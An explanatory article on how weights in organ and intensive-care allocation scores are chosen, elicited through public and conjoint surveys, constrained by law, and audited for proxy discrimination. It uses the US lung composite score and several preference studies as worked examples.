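# Eliciting moral weights for medical allocation algorithms and auditing the rules that use them

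## Allocation scores and the moral weights inside them

An allocation rule ranks patients for a treatment in short supply, such as a donor organ or an intensive care bed. Many of these rules are algorithms that give each patient points for traits such as urgency, expected survival or distance from the donor, and the patient with the highest total gets the first offer. Doctors and statisticians can measure or predict most of the traits, but deciding how many points each trait should earn is a moral judgment. Some of the bodies that write the rules now ask patients, clinicians and the public for their views on it.

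In a hypothetical case, two adults, Ruth and Omar, are candidates for the same donor lung. A statistical model predicts that without a transplant, Ruth will live 60 of the next 365 days and Omar 300. With a transplant, it predicts that Ruth will live 1,200 of the following 1,826 days (five years) and Omar 1,461. Ruth's hospital is 300 nautical miles from the donor. Omar's is 40 nautical miles away, close enough to drive. Omar also once gave a kidney to his brother. Ruth will probably die waiting if Omar gets the lung, but she would probably live a shorter time with it than he would.

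### The score as a weighted sum

A composite score turns the comparison into arithmetic. For each patient,

S = w₁r₁(x₁) + w₂r₂(x₂) + … + wₙrₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the patient's raw value on the first attribute. An attribute is a patient trait or match feature that the rule counts. The rating scale r₁ converts the raw value into a number from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the attribute's weight. If the weights add up to 100, each one is the most points a patient can earn for that attribute. It is also the attribute's moral weight, meaning its share of the whole score, but only over a stated range of the attribute. This condition matters a good deal when an auditor tries to recover weights from rankings.

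The United States has ranked lung candidates this way since 9 March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant policy, adopted the score to replace an older system of tiers. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing for the network's board, sets out the weights and formulas. The table applies them to Ruth and Omar, assuming that both have blood type O and a height that rules out a fifth of donors, and that Ruth also has antibodies that rule out half.

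| Goal | Weight | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival (urgency) | 25 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 25 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| Candidate biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Patient access (under 18, prior living donor) | 25 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 10 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100 | 40.3 | 36.3 |

Ruth gets the offer, by four points.

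### Rating scales and exchange rates

Much of that result comes from the shape of the rating scales. The urgency scale is a curve, r = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24, where d is the predicted number of days the patient will live in the next year without a transplant. Ruth's 60 days give a rating of 0.57 and Omar's 300 days give 0.03. The curve is steep at the urgent end, so losing 30 days of expected survival adds 4.6 points for a patient who had 60 days left and 0.4 points for one who had 330. Miller and Alcorn defend this as fair because a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of the remaining chance of an offer each day, while one who can wait 100 days loses a hundredth.

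The scale for survival after transplant is a straight line instead, r = d/1826, because the committee that designed the score saw it as a measure of total benefit, in which every day counts the same. The biology scales rise steeply again. They use r = (100^p − 1)/99, where p is the share of donors a patient must refuse, so a patient who must refuse half of all donors earns only 9% of the points and one who must refuse nine in ten earns 63%. Childhood and past organ donation each earn all of their points or none. The distance scales stay almost flat out to 45 nautical miles, where teams usually drive, drop between 45 and 90 as flying becomes more common, and then decline slowly.

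Weights and rating scales together set the rule's exchange rates, meaning how much of one attribute makes up for a given loss of another. Omar's donated kidney earns 5 points, and each predicted day of life after transplant earns 25/1826 of a point, so the kidney is worth about a year of predicted survival. Registration before the age of 18 earns 20 points, or four years. These durations are much easier to have an opinion about than "5%" and "20%", and someone who approved the percentages might reconsider after seeing them. On a curved scale, the exchange rate depends on the patient's starting point. The 30 lost days of waiting time offset about 339 days of post-transplant survival for the patient who had 60 days left, and about 31 for the patient who had 330.

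Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Ruth outranks Omar whenever the sum of w × (Ruth's rating − Omar's rating) over all attributes is above zero, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number cannot change the sign of that sum. Weights of 5, 5, 3, 5 and 2 would produce the same list as 25, 25, 15, 25 and 10. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, describes how the network's board raised the weight on placement efficiency to 15% in November 2025 and shrank every other weight in proportion. A past donation was therefore still worth a year of predicted survival, but distance counted for more relative to everything else.

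### Tiers and learned rules

Under the system that the United States used for lungs before 2023, Omar would have come first no matter how ill Ruth was. That system sorted candidates into 36 classes, starting with those within 250 nautical miles of the donor, and compared medical need only within a class. In Miller and Alcorn's example, a patient with a compatible blood type 251 miles away could not pass a patient with an identical blood type at 249, even if the first patient was much sicker. In a tiered system like this, one attribute always overrides the next. Inside the 250-mile circle, a patient gained nothing by being 200 miles closer.

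Tiers are still common. At the end of 2025, American policy for adult hearts had six tiers, defined by clinical condition and urgency (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025, *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*). They relay a complaint from cardiologists that a patient's tier depends partly on the treatment doctors choose, which gives hospitals a reason to choose a treatment that moves the patient into a higher-priority tier.

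The same paper contains a learned rule, one whose parameters come from data or from optimization. Anagnostides and colleagues fitted three models to American transplant records going back to 1987. The models predict, respectively, whether a hospital will accept an offered heart, how long the transplant will last, and how long a patient will survive without it. The researchers combined them into a simulator. Their simplest policy gives each heart to the patient who stands to gain the most years. A more elaborate version adds a term for each blood type, because a patient with type AB will find another heart more easily than a patient with type O. The researchers set the size of these terms by searching for the values that performed best in simulation. The moral judgment is in the objective, total years of life gained, which leaves out considerations such as whether a patient has donated a kidney.

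The lung score is not entirely free of this either. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, a paper by researchers who worked with the network on the score, describes how they used machine learning, simulation and optimization to show the committee the trade-offs of each choice of weights. But the committee chose the weights, and anyone can read them in the policy.

### Four meanings of "the weight"

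People who argue about an attribute's weight often mean different things by "weight". An elicited weight is an estimate based on people's answers. In 2020 the network ran an online exercise in which 196 people compared attributes two at a time, and their answers implied a weight of about 12% for prior living donors. The nominal weight is the one written in the policy's text or code, which gives prior living donors 5 points out of 100.

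The gap between 12% and 5% decides Ruth's case. If the donor weight rises and the other weights shrink in proportion, Omar overtakes her at about 8.6% and leads by 41.0 to 37.3 at 12%. According to Miller and Alcorn, the committee chose the lower figure because points for past donors have to come from another attribute, past donors very rarely need a lung, and the urgency rating should already reflect it if the donation has made a patient sicker. These are respectable reasons, but the exercise closed in October 2020, before the committee had put them forward, so the 12% is not a response to them. When the committee published its proposal for comment in August 2021, some commenters asked for more than 5% for past donors, but the committee kept its figure.

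An endorsed weight is one that stakeholders have accepted after seeing what it implies. Stakeholders are the patients, families, donors, clinicians and members of the public whose judgments the designers seek. The lung score's 20% weight for children comes fairly close to being endorsed. Participants in the exercise had chosen about that level, the committee then looked at simulated transplant rates for children under many different weights, and most of those who responded to the published proposal supported the figure. Public comment is weak endorsement because respondents are self-selected, but it comes after the consequences have been presented.

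A rule's implicit weights are the ones that best describe how it ranks patients, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The old tiered system for lungs had no written weights, so analysts working with the network estimated them from the system's past rankings, a method called revealed preference analysis. For adult donors, they estimated 81% for proximity, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for the candidate's age. "Many folks were shocked to see how heavily [proximity] was weighted," Alcorn recalled in *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, published by UNOS, the nonprofit whose staff did much of the policy work. The figures are approximate; a simple score built from them had a correlation of 80 to 90% with the real rankings.

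Nominal and implicit weights can differ even when the rule is a plain weighted sum. In the 2021 formulas, blood type had a nominal weight of 5, the same as having donated an organ, but it could never change a patient's score by even half a point. Patients with type O are the hardest to match, yet they can still accept about half of all donors, so the steep biology curve gave them only 0.455 points and everyone else less.

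### Where prediction ends and judgment begins

Urgency and post-transplant survival are forecasts, and a forecast can be wrong in a way that a moral weight cannot. HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* goes through the calculation. It begins with a baseline curve S₀(t), the probability that a reference patient is still alive on day t, and raises it to a power that depends on the individual:

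S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x's are facts about the patient, such as age, oxygen needs and six-minute walking distance, and statisticians fit the β's to past patients' records. Adding up the daily survival probabilities over a year, or over five years after a transplant, gives the expected number of days alive. Researchers can test the β's against patients' later outcomes, but they could not use those outcomes to show that 25 was the wrong weight for urgency.

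The network tried to separate the two kinds of question. OPTN (2020) described one stage for ranking the attributes against each other and another for using evidence to convert them into points. The separation is useful but incomplete. Miller and Alcorn argue that a common biology curve makes the comparison between blood type, antibodies and height a matter of medical measurement rather than ethics. The share of donors a patient must refuse is a measurement, but the committee chose a steep curve over a straight line and a gentler curve because it wanted to do most for the patients who are hardest to match.

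The time horizon is another such choice. The older lung score counted survival only in the first year after transplant. About 90% of recipients survive that long, so the measure could not distinguish between most candidates, and the committee moved to five years. Accuracy fell only slightly, mainly because it was already low. The C-statistic, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, went from 60.6% to 59.3%, and a coin toss would score 50%. HRSA warns that its online calculator cannot accurately predict how long any patient will live. Some commenters wanted less weight on post-transplant survival for this reason. The committee kept its weight equal to that of urgency, arguing that total benefit deserved equal standing.

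Predictions can also bring in an attribute that nobody chose to weigh. The score doesn't give adults points for age directly, but its model of post-transplant survival lowers predicted survival with each year of age past 40, most sharply past 70. Some of the 25 points for outcomes are therefore in effect points for being younger, though age also raises predicted urgency, which offsets part of this. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital, objected in a May 2026 comment to HRSA that the weight on long-term survival already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage. A better survival model would not settle whether that is unfair, because the answer depends on values.

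### Why ask anyone

Committees wrote the older rules tier by tier, from distances, blood groups and age bands. The 81% for proximity was a by-product that no one had been able to quantify until the analysts calculated it. A committee that moves to a composite score has to state its weights explicitly. In UNOS's account, Darren Stewart, a research scientist there, explained that the network did not simply pick the weights because clinical data cannot show how much efficiency should count against benefit, so the answer has to come from what the community values.

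A committee also cannot avoid the question by declining to weigh one patient against another. In some years, the American waiting list for hearts has had almost twice as many patients as there were transplants, so any order of offers, including a lottery, leaves some patients without a heart. The order also affects how many die. In simulations that the lung committee commissioned, the old rule led to 435 deaths on the waiting list, while six candidate sets of weights each led to between 231 and 280. The set with the fewest waiting-list deaths gave urgency twice the weight of post-transplant survival. The committee preferred equal weights, which came from the public exercise and did better in the simulations when deaths after transplant were also counted.

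## Deciding whom to ask and which patient traits may count

The result of the public exercise for the lung score depended on who took part and which attributes the organizers had listed. Designers have to choose the participants and attributes before asking any questions, and an auditor will need to know how they chose them.

### Whose judgments to seek

The usual argument for asking the public starts from the fact that the public supplies the organs. Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, treat donated organs as a community resource because the supply depends on people's willingness to donate and on families' consent after a death. In their telephone survey of 604 Jewish Israelis, respondents said they would be significantly more willing to donate if the allocation policy took their preferences into account. What people tell an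 interviewer about a future bereavement is weak evidence of what they would do, so the survey only modestly supports the idea that consultation increases supply.

Clinicians know more than the public about who benefits from a transplant, but that is only part of deciding who should get one. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, studied exchanges in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. They doubt that medical training helps much in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Some doctors seem to agree. Elalouf (2022), in *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs*, describes interviews with Australian kidney specialists who had their own views on equity and social benefit but thought that policymakers and the public should decide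 how to balance the two.

The choice of whom to ask can change the rule. In a survey by Neuberger and colleagues that Elalouf summarizes, members of the public gave priority to age, transplant outcome and time on the waiting list. Family doctors chose age, outcome and the patient's likely work status after the transplant. Hospital clinicians chose outcome, work status and the absence of substance abuse. A rule built from the hospital clinicians' answers might well have given points for likely work status, which was not among the public's main criteria.

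Patients and past donors have to live with the rule, and they know things about waiting and donating that other people don't. Many also stand to gain if particular attributes count. Someone who has waited five years for a kidney benefits from points for waiting time, and a past donor benefits from points for donation. Recording each respondent's situation is a better way to handle this than leaving these groups out. A survey of the waiting list misses patients whose doctors never referred them for a transplant.

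The main objection to this approach is that a popular preference can still be unfair. In the Neuberger survey, all three groups agreed that anti-social behavior should count against a patient's claim to a transplant, but their agreement is not evidence that it should. Preferences can also change with the question. When Elalouf and colleagues asked which criterion mattered least, 43.9% of respondents chose organ donor registration and 24% chose age. Yet when the choice was between a registered donor aged 40 and an unregistered patient aged 20, 36% picked the donor, 20% picked the younger patient, and 41% expressed no preference.

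Defenders of public surveys reply that allocation systems already use somebody's weights, and that the preferences of a dozen committee members are no better a guide to fairness than popularity is. Freedman and colleagues note that committees often set the weights in kidney exchanges ad hoc, by a process that outsiders can't see. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a committee's weights are neutral, but it doesn't show that the public is right. A critic could still prefer a committee that hears evidence and has to give reasons. Johri and Ubel, whom Elalouf cites, argue that transplant policy should follow neither the professionals nor the public alone. Designers can treat survey answers as evidence and override them for stated reasons, as the lung committee did with the weight for past donors. They can also rule out some traits before the survey begins.

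### Asking people which traits are acceptable

Freedman and colleagues put the question of admissible traits to the public first. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.85 each. Participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new allocation policy. Each then named four traits that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility. They kept the categories that more people wanted to include than to exclude:

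| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioral (diet, drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (life expectancy, quality of life) | 8 | 1 |
| Societal contribution | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Most participants did not find race acceptable. The third category had 44 mentions and the fourth had only 18, so the researchers used just the first three in their next survey, which asked new participants to choose between described patients.

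Open questions kept the researchers from imposing their own list, but the answers depend on what comes to mind as well as what people accept. Among those who mentioned a patient's expected future, eight of nine wanted it to count, the same proportion as for age, and no one who mentioned attitude opposed counting it. Neither trait was selected, because few people thought of them. The instructions had also given age as an example of a trait, which probably led more people to mention it. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and suggest that although only nine participants volunteered criminal record, perhaps 30 would have accepted it if asked directly. In a second round, researchers could fix much of this by asking everyone whether each trait on the full list should count. They should also ask whether the trait should raise or lower a patient's priority, since two people who both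 name "dependents" may disagree about that.

### Traits the law excludes or requires

An allocation rule can't lawfully use a prohibited attribute, even if survey respondents support it. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to buy or sell organs for transplant, so a rule cannot award points for payment. The Act also requires the transplant network to address the particular needs of children, which provides a legal basis for giving points to patients under 18.

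The OPTN Final Rule, the federal regulation that governs the network's policies, sets more detailed limits. Its section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Allocation of organs*, requires policies to rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of organs and avoid futile transplants. Priority should run from the most to the least urgent patient, so urgency has to count even if respondents would give it no weight. Policies may consider where a patient lives or is listed only as far as aims like these require. The lung score's points for distance therefore need evidence that distance affects how well the system uses organs, and a public preference for keeping organs local would not be enough. The regulation doesn't mention criminal records or contributions to society, but a committee would struggle to defend using either as medical judgment.

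Disability law further limits which traits may count. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibits disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds. A 2024 rule from HHS, the US health department, applies this to treatment decisions, including those about transplants. Providers may not base these decisions on stereotypes or on a belief that a disabled person's life has less value. *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars denying or limiting care with any tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. This is a problem for quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a health score. If a disability lowers the score to 0.7, five more years for that patient count as 3.5, compared with five for a patient in full health. At the state level, a Maryland statute, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel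 Stack, forbids giving patients a lower place on an organ waiting list solely because of a disability.

Two of the three categories that Freedman and colleagues kept raise problems under rules like these. They represented behavioral health by how much a patient drank before diagnosis, either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) forbids federally funded health facilities to discriminate in treatment against patients because of an alcohol use disorder. Having five drinks a day is not itself a diagnosis, but many patients who drink that much would have the disorder.

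Age is the other. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars hospitals and other covered bodies from using such tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that take any of these traits as an input. According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, this covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software. The rule does not automatically make an age variable illegal, but designers need a justification for it beyond its popularity.

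Law can also require that an attribute count. Israeli law gives kidney candidates two priority points for signing a donor card at least three years before joining the list, and 3.5 for having donated an organ or consented to a relative's donation. Respondents most often called this criterion the least important.

These limits change, so designers should record the date of their legal review. In September 2026 a federal judge struck out the community integration parts of the 2024 disability rule, the disability group AAPD (2026) reported. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026) notes that the settlement behind the ruling left the rest of the rule unchanged, including the provisions on treatment.

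### When an allowed trait stands in for a forbidden one

A trait left off the list can still affect the score through a prediction, as age does in the lung score. Two invented lung candidates, Dana and Ben, have the same age, diagnosis and test results. Ben has used a wheelchair since a spinal injury 20 years ago and needs help with washing and dressing. The rule gives no points for or against disability, but it counts post-transplant survival, as the lung score does. Its survival model includes functional status, meaning how much help a patient needs with daily life. This input is realistic, since *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American allocation systems, lists it among the criteria in the lung score adopted in 2005, along with age and diabetes.

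Suppose the model predicts that Dana has a 60% chance of surviving five years, and that needing help raises the predicted risk of death at any moment by 30%. Ben's chance is then 0.6^1.3, or 51%. If the risk stays constant over time, Dana's expected survival within the five years is 1,430 days and Ben's is 1,334. At the lung score's rate of 25/1826 of a point per day, Ben loses 1.3 points, about a quarter of the points awarded for a past organ donation.

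Whether that loss is fair depends partly on why the model predicts it. Most past patients who needed help may have needed it because their lungs were failing, and people that frail often do badly after surgery. Ben needs help because of a spinal injury. If past patients with similar injuries lived as long as patients like Dana, the forecast is wrong for him, and the designers can correct it by recording why each patient needs help.

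If patients like Ben do die sooner, the forecast is accurate, but whether to use it is still a moral question. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, points out that people whose insurance won't cover necessary treatment have poorer health and shorter lives. An accurate model could therefore give patients a lower place in the queue because they were denied care in the past. The ban on discounting life extension may not cover this case, because the score counts each day of Ben's life the same as each day of Dana's but predicts fewer days for him.

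Deleting functional status might not help either. The lung score also relies on six-minute walking distance, and Ben can't walk. A better check is to compare average points for patients with and without the forbidden trait, then remove the suspected proxy and see how much the gap shrinks. The designers need data on the forbidden trait to do this, even though the rule must not use it.

The legal consequences of such a gap depend on the trait. For race, color and national origin, HHS regulations used to prohibit practices with a discriminatory purpose or effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). In July 2026, HHS ended liability for practices that are discriminatory only in effect. It will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

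### Choosing respondents and recording who answered

Volunteers cost the least to survey, but their answers are the hardest to generalize. The 100 participants in the kidney study ranged in age from 22 to 64 and in politics from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, but these ranges show only that at least one person was at each end. Freedman and colleagues warn that such participants may not represent the population, and they don't recommend using weights from this sample in a real exchange.

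For a quota sample, a polling company recruits until it has a set number of people from each group, such as women over 65 or people without a degree. The sample then matches the population on those traits but may not match it on any others. If people interested in medicine are more likely to join, they will be overrepresented in every quota.

A random sample gives each member of the population a known chance of selection. The Israeli survey drew households at random from areas grouped by location, immigration status, religiosity and income. Interviewers approached 1,438 households, of which 300 did not answer, 526 refused, 8 gave partial answers and 604 (42%) completed the survey. With 604 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points from chance alone, but nonresponse could shift it far more. Of those respondents, 51.3% named medical benefit as the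 most important criterion. The figure for all 1,438 households would be 22% if none of the missing households agreed and 80% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can calculate this range only because Elalouf and colleagues reported every outcome.

The survey left out Arab citizens, who make up about a fifth of Israel's population, so its results cannot represent the whole country. Also, 37% of respondents said they had signed a donor card, while only 14% of Israeli adults are on the register. This imbalance seems to have had little effect on how respondents ranked donor status, since 43.2% of card holders called it the least important criterion, almost the same share as in the whole sample. It could still distort the answers about willingness to donate.

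Designers who want to report a small group's views separately need to recruit extra respondents from that group. The 9% who described themselves as religious come to about 54 people, which gives a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. Surveys of professionals are often smaller still. Elalouf interviewed 25 experts, chosen for long experience and service on transplant committees. Their answers are useful as informed advice but can't give a precise estimate of what Israeli clinicians as a whole think.

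### What to write down before the survey

- The groups consulted, the groups left out, and the reason for each choice.
- Every attribute considered, with its definition and range, and whether public opinion, medical evidence or law decided its fate. For legal reasons, include the provision and the date of the review.
- The inputs to each prediction model, the forbidden traits they might stand in for, and the largest gap in average points between groups that the designers will accept without a further explanation.
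- How respondents were found and paid, what they read, and how many people were invited, unreachable, refused, dropped out or finished.
- Respondents' age, sex, ethnicity, disability and connection to transplantation, next to the same figures for the population they are meant to represent.

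## Conjoint surveys that estimate weights from choices between described patients

Once designers have chosen the respondents and the permitted attributes, they can use a conjoint survey, which health economists call a discrete choice experiment, to estimate how much each attribute should count. Respondents read descriptions of two patients and choose which one should get the organ. The descriptions change from question to question, and an analyst then estimates the weights that best explain the choices. Asking respondents directly how important each attribute is would be less informative, because someone can call both survival and waiting time "very important" without revealing which should take priority when they conflict.

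### Building the questions

Designers first give each attribute a few levels, the values it can take in the descriptions. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, used six attributes with three levels each to survey people in the UK with a stake in kidney transplants. The patients described had waited one month, two years or ten years, were 20, 45 or 65 years old, and had no dependents, one or four. Depending on the tissue match, the new kidney had an 86, 89 or 90% chance of surviving the first year. The other two attributes were additional illnesses, one that mainly shortened life and one that mainly reduced its quality, and each could be absent, moderate or severe.

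Six attributes with three levels each make 729 possible patients and 265,356 possible pairs, so designers have to select a small number of pairs. Many use an orthogonal design, in which the levels of different attributes vary independently. If every older patient in the survey had also waited a long time, researchers couldn't tell which of the two had influenced respondents. Clark and colleagues chose an orthogonal set of 18 pairs and gave each respondent nine. With a set this small, researchers can estimate each attribute's separate effect, but not whether, for example, waiting counts for more when the patient is young.

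Another option is an efficient design, which uses rough estimates of the weights to choose the pairs expected to give the smallest margins of error. In *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs*, Howard, Jan and colleagues (2011) planned to use this design for an Australian survey, estimating the rough weights from a pilot of 100 people. The method depends on those weights being about right.

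Asking each person more questions makes a survey cheaper but tires the respondents. Clark and colleagues kept their questionnaire short partly because many kidney patients suffer from fatigue. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, Street, Street and Flynn (2021) showed 306 Australians 14 pairs of Covid patients each and asked them to choose who should get the last intensive care bed. They paused after the first 49 respondents to check that 14 pairs weren't too many. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study from another field, used six attributes and eight pairs, within the range where earlier research had found no sign of careless answering.

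Designers also have to decide whether to let respondents decline to choose. Clark and colleagues did not, because doctors with one kidney have to give it to someone. They also worried that people who found the choice upsetting would pick "cannot decide" even when they had a preference. When Elalouf and colleagues allowed it, asking Israelis whether a kidney should go to a 30-year-old or a 45-year-old with a similar prognosis, 71.5% had no preference, 20% chose the younger patient and 5% the older. If those with no preference had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the younger patient would have led by about 56% to 41%, which would have looked like a modest preference for youth even though most respondents had none.

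*The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, based on a survey of 1,461 people in October 2020, says an advantage of forced choice is that egalitarian values can't influence the answers. This is a drawback for someone designing an allocation rule, because the belief that two patients have an equal claim is itself a moral judgment worth collecting. Street and colleagues found a good compromise by forcing each choice and then asking whether tossing a coin would have been fairer. Respondents said yes after about 35% of the choices, and equally often whether the two patients' chances of survival were the same or different.

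A pilot can change the list of attributes as well as the wording. The UK researchers began with employment status among their attributes, but some of the 60 pilot respondents objected that it discriminated against people who were retired or too ill to work. Most of the others agreed when asked, and the researchers dropped it. Respondents also wanted the survey to count dependent adults, not just children. They ranked two further traits highly: whether patients follow medical advice and whether the illness was "self-inflicted". Clark and colleagues left both out on the advice of clinicians, who said that kidney failure rarely results from drink or drugs and that patients unlikely to follow treatment would not get a transplant anyway. The final survey therefore contains no evidence about either trait, and its results do not show that pilot respondents cared about them.

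### From choices to weights

To analyze the answers, the analyst gives each described patient a total, V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, which has the same form as a composite score except that the coefficients (the β's) are unknown. Other things also affect the choices, such as a misread line or a consideration the model leaves out, so the patient with the higher total doesn't always win. In the logit model, the most common choice for this work, the probability that a respondent picks patient A over patient B is

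P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

When the two patients' totals are equal, the probability of choosing patient A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A computer searches for the coefficients that make people's answers most probable.

Suppose a survey produces coefficients of 0.8 for ten more years of life gained, 0.6 for being a child and 0.4 for five more years waited. Tom is an adult who would gain 20 years from a transplant and has waited three years. Lena is a child who would gain ten years and has waited six months. Tom scores 0.8 more for life years and 0.2 more for waiting, while Lena scores 0.6 more for being a child, so Tom's total is 0.4 higher. The probability that a respondent picks Tom is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%.

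The exchange rates come from dividing one coefficient by another. A year of life gained and a year of waiting are each worth 0.08, so five years of waiting make up for five life years. Being a child makes up for seven and a half life years. To get moral weights, the analyst adds up the most that each attribute can contribute, 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8, and divides each maximum by that total. Life years then have 44% of the score, childhood 33% and waiting 22%. These shares hold only for the ranges in the survey. If the survey included waits of up to ten years and respondents valued each year of waiting the same as before, waiting could contribute 0.8 and its share would rise to 36%.

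The size of the coefficients also reflects how consistently people answer. If another group had coefficients of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, its exchange rates and shares would be the same, but Tom's lead would be 0.8 and 69% of its answers would favor him. Comparing raw coefficients between groups therefore confuses strong views with consistent answers, a problem that comparing ratios avoids.

A 60% result is also ambiguous, because it could mean that six people in ten always choose Tom or that everyone would choose him six times in ten. Analysts commonly use two models to look for differences between people. In a mixed logit model, each respondent has their own coefficients, drawn from a bell curve. In a latent class model, respondents belong to a few groups, and everyone in a group has the same coefficients.

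The analyst can also estimate a separate coefficient for each level, which helps in choosing a rating scale. In the Australian survey, the coefficients relative to a 25-year-old patient were 0.07 at age 35, −0.06 at 45, −0.16 at 55, −0.40 at 65, −0.70 at 75 and −0.89 at 85. A scale fitted to these answers would be nearly flat until middle age and then fall. A straight line would penalize a 45-year-old much more than the respondents did. Auditors can apply the same method to an algorithm's choices.

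### What kidney patients and professionals chose

Clark and colleagues received answers from 908 patients, 113 healthcare professionals, 41 carers and 48 donors or relatives of deceased donors. They recruited most of the patients through a leaflet in a kidney charity's newsletter, so the respondents were volunteers. Of the patients, 92% were white, compared with 80% of kidney patients in the UK. The researchers used a probit model, which is similar to a logit model. The table gives their results as the years of waiting that would make up for each difference between two patients.

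| Difference between two patients | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| One more percentage point of first-year kidney survival | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| One more dependent | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 25 years younger | 4 | 12 |
| No life-shortening illness rather than a moderate one | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Moderate life-shortening illness rather than a severe one | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| No illness affecting quality of life rather than a moderate one | −2.7 | −1.8 |
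| Moderate illness affecting quality of life rather than a severe one | 4.2 | 9.0 |

For patients, one more dependent was worth about 17 months of waiting. The 15.3 years for a severe life-shortening illness, such as a past heart attack or stroke, is longer than any wait respondents were asked to judge. It is therefore safer to conclude that even ten years of waiting would not make up for the illness than to put 15 years into a formula.

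The two groups differ most clearly on age. Over the ranges in the survey, age accounts for about 15% of the total weight for patients and 29% for professionals, while waiting time accounts for 21% and 13%. Professionals, unlike patients, also gave priority to people with no life-shortening illness over those with a moderate one, such as obesity. Some of the other differences the paper reports as statistically significant are doubtful. For tissue match, the professionals' estimate of 1.3 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.3, which contains the patients' whole interval.

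The oddest result is the negative figure, which means that patients preferred someone with mild asthma to someone with no such illness. Clark and colleagues suggest that many respondents had moderate illnesses themselves. If so, some of the patients' answers reflect sympathy with people like themselves, or self-interest, as well as a general view of who should come first.

The same question arises with tissue matching. Patients from ethnic minorities gave it almost no weight (0.2 years of waiting per percentage point, indistinguishable from zero), while other patients gave it 1.5 years. Minority patients are less likely to find a close match because fewer donors share their tissue types, so they lose out when matching counts for more. They may have been protecting their own chances or responding to an unfairness that other patients had no reason to notice. The answers fit both explanations,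 and the minority group had only 96 people, 27 of them from white minorities such as the Irish.

The samples of carers and donors were too small to give precise estimates. Donors valued an additional dependent at half a year of waiting, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 1.7 years, so their true average could be higher than the patients' or below zero. Even for the whole sample, the model predicted only 63% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the errors come from disagreement between respondents, and some from people who would answer differently if asked again. Clark and colleagues thought that policymakers should consider the weights but not turn them mechanically into a score, because that would push aside other evidence.

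### Surveys of organ and pandemic care since 2020

In *Transplant Physicians' Preferences in Deceased Organ Allocation*, Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2023) surveyed 57 transplant physicians in a German pilot. The largest coefficients were for a patient aged 25 (2.02), good quality of life after the transplant (1.92) and 15 more years of life (1.80). Being a registered donor had a coefficient of 0.62, which means physicians would choose the registered donor over an otherwise identical patient about 65% of the time. A 75% chance of another organ offer, which represented low urgency, lowered priority by only 0.37.

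Oedingen and colleagues concluded that urgency mattered little to these physicians, but they measured urgency by the chance of another offer. That measure is incomplete because a patient can be hard to match and still stable enough to wait. The American lung score separates the two, counting difficulty of matching under biology and urgency under waiting list survival. The physicians might have given urgency far more weight if the questions had stated each patient's risk of dying within a month.

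For their Australian survey on intensive care, Street and colleagues recruited respondents from an online panel, with quotas for age and gender. In the basic logit model, which averages over respondents, having a child aged 5 to 12 raised the log-odds of a patient being chosen by 0.96, and a fall in the chance of survival from 50% to 25% lowered them by 0.52. About 61% of the time, respondents would therefore choose a parent of a child that age with a 25% chance of survival over an otherwise identical patient with no dependents and a 50% chance. The guidelines for intensive care in Australia and New Zealand put survival first and mention caring responsibilities only for patients who are otherwise equal.

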